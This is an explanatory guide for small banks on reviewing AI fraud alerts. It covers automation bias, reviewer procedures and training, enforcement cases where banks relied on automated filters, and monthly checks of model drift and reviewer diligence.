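So people who judge first can still be misled by the AI, although the figures don't show how the experts would have done if they had seen its estimate first. Judging first also leaves a record. If the invented bank's reviewers write down a first verdict and then a final one, a manager can later count how often the system's advice led them to correct a wrong verdict and how often it did the reverse. If the extra step takes a minute per alert, it adds nearly seven hours of work a month for 400 alerts.

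A system can also show how uncertain it is. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment to test how this affects decisions, with participants from the US Military Academy and the general public. Each participant identifies an aircraft as friendly or hostile, sees a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst with high or low stated confidence, and may then change the answer. Because the recommendation is right or wrong at random, the experiment can measure both automation bias and how often people dismiss good advice. A credit union association could build a similar test from closed fraud alerts.

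Reviewers need only a few seconds to read an uncertainty estimate, but it can mislead them. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model's raw confidence is often badly calibrated. Even if the figure is correct, a reviewer who reads "4% of alerts like this are fraud" may take it as permission to release the payment. The screen could also show the expected loss, which is $400 for a $10,000 transfer with a 4% chance of fraud.

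Requiring a written reason makes the reviewer do some work before she agrees. In a review of the research, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Conti (2026) concludes that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, but that putting more effort into verification makes people less complacent about wrong recommendations. That supports asking for evidence ("called customer, she described the roof repair") more than asking for an opinion ("looks fine").

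Many systems prompt reviewers for a reason only when they override the recommendation. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests this is a mistake, because it makes agreeing easier than overriding. The bank should ask for the same short note either way. At 30 seconds each, 400 notes a month take three hours and 20 minutes.

The last remedy is to vary what reviewers see, for example by hiding the score on one alert in ten. This costs almost nothing, but a small bank can't learn much about detection from it, because the forty alerts a month with hidden scores would contain only one or two frauds. The bank could still see whether reviewers phone fewer customers when the score is visible. It could also put the explanation behind a button for reviewers to open when they want to check a fact. If explanations slow reviewers down as much as SHAP slowed the retailer's analysts, leaving them closed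 would save up to 16 seconds per alert, or less than two hours a month.

None of these studies measured how much money the four remedies save in fraud review. The remedies take little enough time for a bank to try them anyway, starting with the first verdict because it also helps show whether the others are working.

### What carries over to a small bank

The retailer's analysts usually decided within about a minute and did not call anyone. The senior colleague contacted customers, and the researchers assumed that this colleague got every case right. At the invented bank, the same reviewer assesses the case and calls the customer, so the experiments are most relevant to her decision about whether to call.

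Seeing the score at that point made the analysts more certain, and they asked for help less than half as often, but their losses did not clearly fall. A bank can reasonably worry that a score, or an agent's summary, will also reduce phone calls. It has less reason to pay extra for explanations to improve decisions, although it still needs them to check facts and keep records.

No published experiment seems to have tested reviewers in a small bank, or in any queue where only about 4% of alerts are fraud and the reviewer can phone the customer. None seems to have measured whether fraud reviewers notice what an AI agent leaves out, either. The bank can at least track how often its own reviewers phone customers. Suppose they phoned about 300 of the 400 alerts' customers in the month before the vendor added written summaries, and about 200 in the month after. The fraud officer should then pull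 the alerts that reviewers closed without a call and check three months later how many of those customers have reported a fraud.

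## Training staff to handle an alert

*Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the ways of reducing over-reliance on AI into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that teach them how reliable the system is. A bank or credit union can do the first by giving staff a fixed procedure for handling alerts, and the second by training them on the system's error rates and the kinds of fraud it tends to miss.

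### The procedure

The invented bank's reviewers follow eight steps:

1. Read the payment and the account's recent history before looking at the score.
2. Write down a first view: release, stop or unsure.
3. Open the score and the reasons, and check each reason against the account.
4. Look for one fact that the model did not have.
5. Contact the customer through a channel that was on file before the suspicious activity began.
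6. Decide.
7. Record the fact that settled the decision.
8. Escalate if a release is above $5,000, if the customer's story doesn't fit the records, or if the time limit is close.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that checks software for security flaws, summarises research that supports having reviewers judge a payment before they see its score. The reviewer still knows that the system flagged the payment, so her first view is never fully independent. If the vendor's software can't hide the score, she can open the account in the core processor's software first.

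According to the same paper, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check "new phone, first used Monday" in seconds, so the third step should take about a minute.

In the fifth step, a phone number added in the past week is not safe to call, because a thief who takes over an account may change the number. The reviewer also never asks for a password or a one-time code, since criminals posing as the bank ask for these. If the alert concerns money laundering, she speaks to the compliance officer before contacting the customer.

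### An honest customer who looks like a victim

A retired teacher uses the bank's app to send $4,800 to a new payee. The system scores the payment 962 out of 999 and holds it.

The reviewer starts with the customer's account. The customer is a teacher with a balance of $9,000, and his largest transfer in the past year was $600. On Monday someone reset his password and logged in from a new phone. The reviewer writes "stop, probably an account takeover".

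Then she opens the reasons for the alert, "new device" and "unusual amount". Both are true, but she has already taken them into account, so they should not make her more confident.

In the account notes, she finds a teller's note that the model did not have. On Monday the teller wrote that the teacher had come into the branch with a broken phone, shown his driving licence and asked for help setting up the app on a new one. That explains the phone and the password, but not the payment.

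She calls the landline number the bank has had on file since 2014 and asks what the payment is for and how he got the account details. If she asked "Are you buying a car?", he could just agree. He says he is buying a used car for his granddaughter. He drove it on Tuesday, and the seller wrote the account number on the bill of sale. Nobody has told him to hurry or to hide anything from the bank.

She releases the payment and records, "Teller saw customer set up new phone Monday. Customer on landline: car, test-driven Tuesday, details from bill of sale." She has spent 12 minutes on the alert, four of them on the phone. Her first verdict was wrong, but she changed it because of two new facts, and the log shows both verdicts.

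### A victim who insists

Now suppose the teacher has fallen for a scam. He uses his old phone and his usual password, so the score is just above the threshold. He answers the landline and confirms he is sending $4,800 for a car.

A reviewer who has practised only on account takeovers would release the money at this point. The call has confirmed who sent the payment, which nobody doubted, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether the car exists.

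So she keeps asking questions, and the teacher says he hasn't seen the car. The seller texted him the account number, said another buyer will pay at six, and suggested telling the bank that the money is for family. The teacher adds that it is his money and he wants it sent.

He believes what he is saying, so the reviewer needs evidence from a source other than him or the model. A general warning about scams is easy to dismiss, so she can name the two details that worry her, the unseen car and the cover story. She can also suggest that he look at the car before he pays, since an honest seller should have little objection.

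If the customer still insists, the employee passes the alert to the fraud officer, who calls him again or invites him to the branch, where he may know someone. Staff should not phone a relative without the customer's agreement. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* describes BankSafe, a course that teaches bank staff to protect older customers. In its pilot, the suspected exploiter was a family member in 70% of the cases where staff saved money.

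Staff in that pilot often delayed a suspicious payment or put a hold on the account. The invented bank cancels a payment when its hold expires, and the teller can resend it the next morning. How long a US bank may refuse a customer's own instruction depends on state law and the account agreement. The bank's lawyer should settle this before the first call with a customer who objects, so that the reviewer does not have to guess.

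### What staff may not say

Either alert could lead to a suspicious activity report. Staff are not allowed to tell the customer that the bank has filed one, or say anything else that would reveal it. They can still talk about the payment. The reviewer can ask what the car cost and explain that the bank is holding the money while it checks.

An employee can't tell a customer "we had to report this". She also shouldn't say "don't worry, we haven't reported you", because a customer who doesn't hear that next time can infer that he has been reported. The safest training teaches all staff to tell every customer the same thing: "I can't discuss how the bank reviews accounts, but I can help you with this payment."

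Staff should be just as careful with account notes. BankSafe staff used them to warn other branches about someone who seemed to be stealing from a customer, and the teller's note about the broken phone saved the teacher a long delay. But many employees can read these notes, so staff should write down what happened and never mention a report.

### What reviewers should know about the model

Reviewers can learn what share of the bank's alerts are fraud by using 80 slips of paper, each representing a flagged payment, with three marked "fraud" to match the bank's rate. Releasing all 80 payments without review would lose $6,000, while reviewing them would cost $720.

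The average also hides large differences between alerts. The invented bank had 4,800 alerts last year, 180 of them fraud. Suppose that 300 of the alerts combined a new phone with a changed password, and that 60 of these were fraud. The fraud rate would be one in five for those alerts and about one in 38 for the rest. A reviewer who knows only the average will be too relaxed about alerts that combine a new phone with a changed password.

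She also needs a one-page list of what the model handles badly. The invented bank's list has four entries: scams in which the customer pays from his own phone, methods that appeared after the last update, large farm payments at harvest, and any day when the online-banking company's data arrive incomplete. The bank drew these entries from the vendor's answers and from frauds it had missed.

Anchin advises community banks to train staff to interpret the system's recommendations and act on them. Staff need just as much training in when to reject a recommendation. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes clear guidance on when to question or verify an AI's output as one of its measures against over-reliance.

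The invented bank requires stronger evidence to release a flagged payment than to hold one the system passed. To release a payment with a high score, the reviewer needs a fact that explains the flag, such as one in the teller's note. An impression such as "he sounded honest" is not enough. A teller's specific worry is enough to hold a payment the system passed, because a wrong hold costs about $10 by the bank's estimate and a missed fraud costs $2,000.

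### Training by role

| Role | Must be able to | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tellers and call staff | Spot warning signs, ask open questions, write a useful account note, phone the fraud team, keep reports secret | A colleague plays a customer in each branch; the fraud officer reads ten notes |
| Reviewers | Follow the eight steps, explain the base rate, name the blind spots, overrule the system in both directions | Twenty closed cases, counting missed frauds and wrongly stopped payments separately; two practice calls |
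| The manager who owns the system | Work out detection rate and precision, change the threshold, explain a jump in alerts, switch the system off | She explains last month's figures and does the switch-off while someone from outside the team watches |
| The board | Say what the system may do alone, read the monthly figures, ask what it missed | Directors get a report with a worrying change in it and say what they would ask |

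Tellers often have information that the model lacks. Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2019), in *Safeguarding Older People from Financial Abuse*, surveyed 898 staff at five Irish banks, and 66.5% had at some point suspected that someone was financially abusing a customer. Much of a teller's training is therefore about reporting suspicions.

The Financial Stability Board recommends basic training for all staff on automation errors, over-reliance and unusual model behaviour, with separate training for specialists and for the board of directors. It also recommends using incidents and near misses in the training material, which a small bank can do cheaply by drawing on its own cases.

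Training on money laundering is compulsory, often for the same staff who handle fraud alerts. FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, has proposed a rule that lists ongoing employee training as one of four required parts of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. The OCC's *Community Bank BSA/AML Examination Procedures* (2025) tell examiners to check that training covers the board, the compliance staff and everyone else whose duties require it. Examiners also look for dates, materials, attendance records and how the bank dealt with staff who missed a session. They may ask staff how they investigated particular alerts, so reviewers should practise explaining their decisions aloud.

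These procedures have applied since February 2026 to banks with up to $30 billion in assets that the OCC's community bank group supervises, according to American Banker's *OCC simplifies AML rules, explores 'anticompetitive' cores*. They do not specifically cover fraud alerts, but a bank can use the same training records for both.

### Evidence that training works

The best evidence from banks comes from the pilot of BankSafe, an online course developed by AARP, the US organisation for people over 50. Staff work through games, videos and realistic cases at their own pace. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) compares trained and untrained employees at nearly 500 bank and credit union branches over six months. Trained staff saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for untrained staff, and reported more than four times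 as many suspected cases. Their scores on a knowledge test rose by 133%, compared with 33% for untrained staff.

The twelvefold difference in savings may depend heavily on one customer. The trained group saved a total of $900,915, which implies about 1,040 employees. Next Avenue reports that a single customer avoided losing $500,000. If the total includes that case, the remaining savings average about $385 per trained employee, still more than five times the average for untrained employees.

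Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019) notes that AARP's own programme director co-wrote the evaluation of the training pilot with a Virginia Tech researcher. Trained staff may also have become better at recording what they stopped. The pilot tested whether front-line staff noticed exploitation of older customers, not whether reviewers handled a model's alerts well. Even so, its results are a good reason to train tellers.

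In a randomised trial from social care, *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse* (Harries, Davies and colleagues, 2014), 154 health and social care students rated 28 written cases for signs of financial abuse. Half then read how experienced professionals weigh the clues, and all of them rated 15 more cases. The correlation between the trained students' ratings and the experts' rose from 0.45 to 0.71. The untrained group's correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.55, a change that could be due to chance, so practice without guidance did little.

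But agreement with experts is not the whole story. Harries, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and enhancing risk thresholds in the detection of elder financial abuse*, counted hits and false alarms in the same trial:

| Group | Abuse cases recognised | Other cases wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, before | 67% | 41% |
| Trained, after | 85% | 44% |
| Untrained, first set | 69% | 44% |
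| Untrained, second set | 69% | 33% |

The groups scored almost the same, 0.76 and 0.75, on a combined measure of how well people tell the two kinds of case apart. The training mainly made the students more willing to suspect abuse.

The training can still be worthwhile for a bank. If reviewers at the invented bank performed at the two groups' final rates, the trained ones would stop 2.4 more frauds a month, worth $4,800, and wrongly stop 42 more honest payments, at a cost of about $420. Rates from written cases won't carry over exactly, and the trial treated the experts' opinion as the correct answer. The result is mainly a reason to count both missed frauds and wrongly stopped payments when testing reviewers, because a reviewer who stops every payment will catch every fraud.

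Harries and colleagues also cite two earlier studies relevant to the format of training. In one, people who attended a face-to-face course on elder abuse improved, while those who received printed material did not. In the other, trainee psychiatrists knew more after a short session but were still reluctant to ask patients about abuse, for fear of causing offence. A reviewer may be just as reluctant to ask a retired teacher whether someone told him to lie, so she should practise asking the question aloud.

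Closed cases give better feedback than live alerts because the trainee learns the outcome right after deciding, whereas a live scam may take weeks to surface. The practice set needs a higher share of fraud than the real queue, perhaps eight cases in 20, and the trainer should tell reviewers this, or they will expect the same share at work.

Some of these cases should show the system being wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when they saw reasons why the AI might be mistaken than when they saw reasons in its favour. This supports such training only indirectly, because people saw the reasons alongside the advice and not in a course. Reviewers already see 385 false positives a month but rarely see the five frauds that scored too low, so the missed frauds are better training cases.

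The evidence is weaker on how often to repeat training. Harries and colleagues tested their students immediately after training, and the BankSafe pilot followed staff for six months but did not compare refresher schedules. A short session every quarter is a reasonable guess. AARP (2024) offers short videos and tip sheets for refreshers.

### What a small bank can copy from Wintrust

Raymond Olsen, who runs fraud management at Wintrust, regularly visits each of the bank's 170 locations to talk about current frauds. He told Hintze that staff can overlook an email or a virtual presentation, but "when I'm in front of them, it's very hard to ignore me". His team also trains new bankers and tellers twice a month and encourages them to phone its analysts and investigators, or Olsen himself. Customers get sessions too, including a seminar on scams against older people that was planned for one hour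 and lasted three.

Hintze gives no figures on how much fraud the visits prevent. Wintrust has a fraud team and enough new staff to fill two training sessions a month, while the invented bank has five branches and hires a few tellers a year. Its fraud officer can visit each branch once a quarter and train each new teller in the first week. The bank can also copy the habit of phoning the fraud team at no cost, provided someone is available to answer.

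A compliance specialist in the same article recommends training after each new type of fraud, and "autopsies" in which staff trace how a fraud began, which control failed and what employees or customers need to learn from it. For a small team, half an hour a month spent reviewing one missed fraud and one wrongly held payment would be enough.

### One reviewer with other duties

The invented bank has two part-time reviewers. Many small banks have only one, who also handles disputed card payments or opens accounts. At 13 alerts a day, a sole reviewer who took two weeks off would leave 182 alerts, or about 36 hours of work, for someone else. The OCC's examiners ask whether a bank's anti-money-laundering controls would keep working when staff change, and the same question applies to fraud alert review.

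The bank therefore trains a backup, in this case an assistant in the loan department. She reviews alerts one afternoon a month to stay in practice. She has her own login because, if she used the reviewer's, the log would show the reviewer's name on her decisions.

Duties are harder to separate on a small team. Someone who can change a customer's phone number and release a held payment could steal from that customer and confirm the payment herself. The OCC's procedures for money-laundering compliance call for separation "to the extent possible", which allows for a team of two that can't divide everything. The invented bank has three rules: nobody reviews an alert on her own account or a relative's, nobody releases a payment after changing that customer's contact details, and, except in an emergency, the person who sets the threshold does not review alerts.

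A bank with only one reviewer can have someone else check that person's decisions afterwards. Each month, the chief financial officer could pick ten closed alerts to read, along with every release above $5,000. That takes about two hours.

Outsourced reviewers can cover nights and weekends, but they won't know the customers, and they'll see the teller's note only if the bank gives them access. The invented bank would let them contact customers and release payments under $500, but they would have to leave larger ones until morning. It would also train them on the same 20 closed cases as its own staff. The OCC expects outside agents who do anti-money-laundering work for a bank to be trained. McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* explains that existing guidance forbids sharing suspicious activity reports with overseas personnel except in limited circumstances, which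 restricts what reviewers abroad can see.

### The first year

This calendar assumes two reviewers, one backup, one manager, 30 tellers and call staff, and seven directors.

| Month | Session | Who attends | Hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vendor demonstrates thresholds, logs and the off switch | Manager | 4 |
| 1 | Base rate, reasons, blind spots and the eight steps, with 20 closed cases | Reviewers, backup, manager | 6 |
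| 1 | What the system may do alone and what the board will see | Board | 1 |
| 2 | Practice calls, including the scam victim who insists | Reviewers, backup | 2 |
| 2 | Warning signs, questions, account notes and secrecy | Tellers and call staff | 1.5 |
| 3–12 | One missed fraud and one wrong hold each month | Reviewers, backup, manager | 5 in total |
| 4, 7, 10 | Branch visit | Tellers and call staff | 1.5 in total |
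| 6, 12 | Twenty new closed cases | Reviewers, backup | 4 in total |
| 9 | Rehearsal of a Friday-night attack, with the manager away | Reviewers, backup | 2 |
| 12 | The year's results | Board | 1 |

Each reviewer spends 19 hours a year in training, the manager 15, each teller three and each director two. That makes 176 hours, plus perhaps 40 for the manager to prepare. At $45 an hour, the training costs about $9,700 a year, which it recovers if it prevents five average frauds or two account takeovers. The tellers' sessions have the best supporting evidence, which is a reason to keep them even though they take up half of the 176 hours.

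## What goes wrong when flags are trusted too much

Trained reviewers can't correct a system's mistakes if the bank stops asking them to look. In 2020, Bank of America let an automated filter, rather than reviewers, decide claims from people who said thieves had used their benefit cards. The fullest account is the *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

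### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states on prepaid debit cards. A cardholder who noticed a withdrawal she hadn't made could ask for the money back. Until late September 2020, the bank's staff might compare the withdrawal's location with her home address, check the cash machine's footage, or contact her.

Claims surged that summer. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*, thieves were stealing from genuine cardholders, and criminals who had obtained benefits by fraud were also filing false claims to get more.

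On September 28, the bank began running these claims through a filter with three indicators, which the CFPB does not name. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it and froze the account without investigating further. A woman who reported a stolen $300 could lose access to the rest of her benefits. In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that deciding which cases were fraudulent would require a "detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable". The CFPB concluded that the bank knew, or should have known, that the filter would sometimes be wrong.

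The bank decided claims from over 100,000 cardholders based only on the filter's result, a practice it ended in June 2021. It also applied the filter retroactively to Californians' claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back on more than 11,000 of them. Until at least December 2021, it corrected those reversals only if the cardholder asked.

Cardholders went weeks, sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car. In California, the bank generally told them to prove their identity to the state's employment agency, which had resolved only 1% of its incoming calls that August. Until March 2021, the only way around this was a hardship complaint that reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the press.

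The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and estimated that customers would receive hundreds of millions in redress. The OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also barred the bank from rejecting a claim or freezing one of these accounts solely because of an automated filter.

More than 100,000 Californians are suing Bank of America, and a federal court ruled in August 2026 that it must face trial (Daily Journal, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*, 2026). The bank argues that new evidence of benefits fraud makes the case impossible to try as a class action (Perera, *BofA Says Fraud Findings Doom Calif. Benefit Card Classes*, 2026).

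### What carries over to a small bank

Bank of America had $2.5 trillion in assets, and its filter was a short list of indicators rather than a model that ranks payments. Its managers also chose to drop the investigations, so the case doesn't show that careful reviewers made mistakes because they relied on a machine. The experiments on automation bias are better evidence for that.

A small bank could still make the same choice for the same reason, because an attack can trigger far more alerts than two reviewers can handle. Suppose the invented bank responds by freezing every account that shows both a new phone and a changed password. Only 60 of last year's 300 alerts with that combination were fraud, so automatic freezes would have locked 240 honest customers out of their accounts.

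A small bank may also depend on another company to undo a mistake. If only the vendor can lift a freeze and its support line is closed on Sunday, the customer has to wait, much as the Californians had to wait for the state agency.

Wells Fargo, another very large bank, froze more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Those customers could not get to their money for at least two weeks on average, according to the CFPB.

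Green Dot Bank in Utah is far smaller, although its nationwide prepaid-card business makes it unusual. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Order to Cease and Desist*, in May and June 2020 the bank had no reasonable procedure for legitimate customers to unblock cards that received unemployment benefits. Green Dot neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The Federal Reserve Board (2024) fined the company $44 million for several violations together and did not find that a filter alone had made the decisions to block cards.

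It isn't clear whether the same thing has happened at a community bank or credit union. If it has, there may be no public record, since a bank that wrongly freezes 30 accounts is much less likely to face a published order than one that freezes a million.

### Approving without reviewing

The rest of this section uses the invented bank to illustrate six ways that trust in a system can go wrong. They come from reasoning about how the work is set up, and there is little evidence on how common each is in small banks.

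Suppose the vendor's software now adds a recommendation to each of the 400 monthly alerts. It recommends releasing 360 payments, three of them fraudulent, and stopping 40, of which 12 are fraudulent. A reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click, but rejecting it may require a phone call. If she accepts all 360 releases without reading the alerts, she is right more than 99% of the time, and she hears about her three mistakes weeks later, if at all.

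Signs that staff trust flags too much are alerts closed within a minute or two, notes with identical wording, and few calls to customers. The Financial Stability Board also advises institutions to investigate when people consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them. The simplest check is for a manager to compare ten notes with the phone records and look for notes marked "called customer" with no matching call.

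### Treating an unflagged payment as safe

About one in 40,000 unflagged payments at the invented bank is fraudulent, so staff are right to let nearly all of them through. But it is a mistake to let a payment through just because it wasn't flagged when somebody has a specific reason to worry about it.

Suppose tellers question one in five of the frauds that the system misses and one in 5,000 honest payments. Each month they would question one fraud and about 40 honest payments, so a payment they question has about a 2.4% chance of being fraudulent. That is well above the 0.95% at which reviewing a $2,000 payment pays for itself. A reviewer who answers a teller's concern with "the system passed it" is ignoring useful evidence, and after hearing that a few times, the teller will probably stop calling.

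A payment may also have no flag because the model never scored it. U.S. Bank, one of the largest in the country, let non-customers send cash through a money transmitter at its branches but left those transfers out of its monitoring software. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), employees referred some of the transfers to the compliance department, which did not investigate the referrals until June 2013, four years after the service began.

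The bank can detect unscored payments by comparing the number it sent with the number the vendor scored. If it sent 200,000 and the vendor scored 197,000, someone has to find the other 3,000. The bank can also count referrals from tellers, because a fall from 40 a month to five is more likely to mean that tellers are discouraged than that customers are safer.

### Alert fatigue

When 3.75% of alerts involve fraud, a reviewer has about a 15% chance of handling 50 in a row that involve none. She may then spend less time on the fifty-first, even though it is just as likely to involve fraud as the first.

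Tired reviewers are likely to spend less time on alerts late in a shift, or to release more fraudulent transactions on busy days. The manager can compare the first and last five alerts of each shift over a month.

The bank should try to remove useless alerts, because asking tired people to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long. It can sort last year's 4,800 alerts by their main reason code. If one code led to 600 alerts and no fraud, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of such alerts are fraud. For payments of around $2,000, that is too few to justify a review. Dropping that code would save 120 hours a year.

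Broad suppression rules are riskier. Once an account had triggered an alert at U.S. Bank, the same monitoring rules could not produce another for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. A limited review of three of those rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 useful alerts. So after the invented bank has checked the roofer, it could stop alerts about ordinary payments to him but should keep alerts about other payees and new phones on that customer's account.

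### Verdicts that train the model

Many vendors retrain their models on reviewers' verdicts, so a habit in the review team can become part of the model. Suppose every spring the reviewers stop ten large farm payments, fail to reach the farmers, and record all ten as fraud. The next version of the model learns to give such payments higher scores. The following spring, the higher scores make the reviewers more confident about stopping the payments. The model and the reviewers now agree, although nobody has confirmed that any of the payments were fraudulent.

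The same process can hide real fraud. If reviewers release scam payments because the customer insists, and record them as false positives, the next version of the model may score similar scams too low to raise an alert. The monthly report will then show fewer false positives even though the model is missing more scams.

When a vendor trains one model on verdicts from 140 banks, any one small bank's mistakes have less effect on it. Mistakes do more harm if many of the banks habitually make the same ones, or if the vendor adjusts the model separately for each client.

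The warning sign is that reviewers' verdicts agree with the system's scores more and more often while customers report as much fraud as before. To prevent this, the bank labels a payment "fraud" or "honest" in the data it sends to the vendor only when it has evidence from outside the system, such as a customer's confirmation or a later fraud report. It labels the rest "unknown" and sends corrections when new reports arrive.

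Bank of America's reversal of 11,000 paid claims shows how easily records can come to match a filter's output. The CFPB did not find that the bank trained a model on those records, but a model trained on them would have learned from the filter's output instead of the investigators' conclusions.

### Skills lost through disuse

When an AI agent finds the records and writes the summary, reviewers get less practice doing this themselves. The bank may not notice the loss of skill until the agent fails and, for example, a reviewer hired last year doesn't know which screen shows password resets.

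The bank can check for this by having reviewers work one morning a month with the agent off and the scores hidden. Half a day's alerts, six or seven, take about 80 minutes to review. The manager records how long the reviews took and which records each reviewer opened, then compares both with earlier months. If reviews without the agent used to take 12 minutes and now take 20, the bank needs more practice sessions, or at least more time set aside for reviews during the agent's next outage.

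Bank of America went more than eight months without its usual checks on claims its filter flagged. A small bank with only two reviewers could lose much of its knowledge in less time than that if one of them resigned.

### Drift and vendor updates

Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when customers, payments or fraud methods change after the vendor trains the model. It is usually gradual, but an update or a broken data feed can change the results overnight. In all three cases, the system keeps producing scores and the screen looks the same.

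The detection rate is slow to show a problem. A system that normally catches 75% of 20 monthly frauds will catch 12 or fewer in about one month in ten by chance alone. Catching only 36 of 60 in a quarter would be strong evidence of a decline, because a result that low would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But customers can take up to three months to report fraud, so the bank might not have that evidence until six months after the decline began.

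Scores and reason codes give an earlier warning. Suppose about 2,000 payments a month normally score above 700. Chance alone would rarely move that count by more than about 90. Paydays and harvests can move it further, so the bank should compare it with the same month last year. If the count suddenly fell to 1,500, the bank would have reason to call the vendor that day.

After an update, the bank asks the vendor to rescore the backtest file, in line with the Financial Stability Board's suggestion to repeat the tests from before launch. If the old threshold now produces 250 alerts a month instead of 400, the scores may have shifted without changing how the payments rank. The bank can check by counting the frauds among the 400 highest-scoring payments in each month. If the count is the same as before, the bank only has to reset the threshold, but if it is lower, the model has become worse at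 ranking this bank's payments. A higher count is weaker evidence of a change in the model's ranking ability, because the vendor may since have trained the model on those payments.

The bank should also check that the system carries out the bank's decisions. Between October 4 and December 2, 2020, Bank of America's filter flagged accounts that the bank meant to freeze but didn't. It froze most of them around December 17, after discovering the fault. Green Dot had the opposite problem in the summer of 2020, when a payment processor's error in moving data left holds on customers' money for several days after their purchases had settled. A weekly list of flagged accounts that haven't been frozen, and of holds past their time limit, would reveal either fault.

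If the results are slightly worse, the Financial Stability Board suggests more tests and closer monitoring. If they are much worse, a bank can limit the system to lower-risk uses until the vendor fixes it. The invented bank might keep the holds but stop the automatic blocks on outgoing transfers.

### Why the override rate settles nothing alone

The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject, so it applies only when the system makes recommendations. If the system only holds payments for review and reviewers release 385 out of 400, the 96% "override rate" just reflects the low base rate of fraud.

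With the vendor's new recommendations, the rate is easier to interpret, but very different reviewers can still have similar rates. The improved system in this table recommends stopping 16 payments, 14 of them fraudulent, and releasing 384, one of them fraudulent.

| System | Reviewer | Override rate | Frauds released | Honest payments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Judges every case correctly | 7.75% | 0 | 0 |
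| Current | Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 3 | 28 |
| Current | Releases everything unread | 10% | 15 | 0 |
| Improved | Judges every case correctly | 0.75% | 0 | 0 |
| Improved | Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 1 | 2 |

The reviewer who releases everything has the highest override rate, so a manager might think she is the most independent member of the team. With the improved system, the perfect reviewer and the idle one differ by only three decisions in 400. A low override rate may therefore mean either that the model is good or that nobody is checking its flags.

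Counting overrides of stop recommendations separately from overrides of release recommendations helps. The reviewer who releases everything rejects all 40 recommendations to stop a payment and none of the 360 to release one, and this would be obvious in the first month.

### A monthly check for a small team

The Financial Stability Board recommends that people who did not help design an AI system should monitor it. At the fictional bank, the chief financial officer collects five numbers each month. The bank chose the limits in this table itself, and crossing one is a reason to investigate but does not by itself show that a reviewer did poor work.

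| Figure | When to look closer | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, counted separately for "stop" and "release" | The total falls below 15 or rises above 50, or one kind disappears | The vendor has changed the model |
| Review time | The median falls below 8 minutes, or more than 40 alerts close within 2 minutes | One check of a shared payee settled 30 alerts |
| Seeded cases | A reviewer misses a fraud or stops an honest payment | The case was unusually hard |
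| Released payments that customers later reported as fraud | Four or more from one month | One scam reached several customers |
| Complaints about holds, blocks and freezes | Two about the same rule, or any about a missed time limit | A busy holiday weekend |

A seeded case is one with a known answer, placed among real alerts. The bank takes an old case, changes the names, and loads it into a test account that can't send money. A colleague plays the customer if the reviewer calls. Reviewers know seeded cases exist but not which ones they are. If the vendor's software has no test accounts, the manager can hand out closed cases on paper, although reviewers will then know it's a test.

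The invented bank tests its reviewers with four frauds and two honest payments a month. Two of the frauds should carry a recommendation to release, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation would otherwise pass. The bank includes the honest payments to detect reviewers who stop everything. It has to remove all six from its statistics and from the verdicts it sends to the vendor.

Four seeded frauds are enough to quickly identify a reviewer who reads nothing, but they can miss a smaller weakness. A reviewer who misses one fraud in five has a 41% chance of catching all four. The bank would need to give her 14 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If it seeds four a month for the whole team, that takes more than three months when one person gets them all and about seven when two reviewers share them. The bank should therefore add up results over several months before it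 draws conclusions about anyone.

The outcomes of released payments come from real cases, but they arrive late. In November, the chief financial officer checks which of August's released payments customers have since reported as fraud. If the reviewers normally release one fraudulent payment a month, they would release four or more by chance in only about one month in 50.

Complaints are also worth reading individually. The CFPB credited customers' complaints with helping it detect some of Wells Fargo's illegal conduct, and the Federal Reserve reviewed Green Dot's practices after consumer complaints. Bank of America's executives heard about some hardship cases only when a politician, lawyer or journalist raised them. At the invented bank, tellers and call staff therefore pass on every complaint about a hold, including those made in passing. A low number of complaints doesn't prove that all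 is well, since some customers leave without complaining.

The figures are most useful together. Suppose overrides fall from 31 to 8 in the month after an update. The model has probably improved if the median review time stays at 12 minutes, reviewers judge the seeded cases correctly, and few released payments turn out to be fraud. But if the median review time has dropped to four minutes and a reviewer has released a seeded fraud that came with the wrong recommendation, the team has probably started to trust the new version too much.

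### Finding the frauds that nobody flagged

None of those five figures covers the five frauds a month that the system misses. Random audits of unflagged payments hardly ever find them either. Even 500 payments a month, which would take 100 hours to review, contain only

500 × 5 / 199,600 = 0.0125

frauds on average, or one about every 80 months.

A sample with no fraud in it is also falsely reassuring. If reviewers find none in 500 payments, the true share is probably below 0.6%, which could still mean almost 1,200 missed frauds a month.

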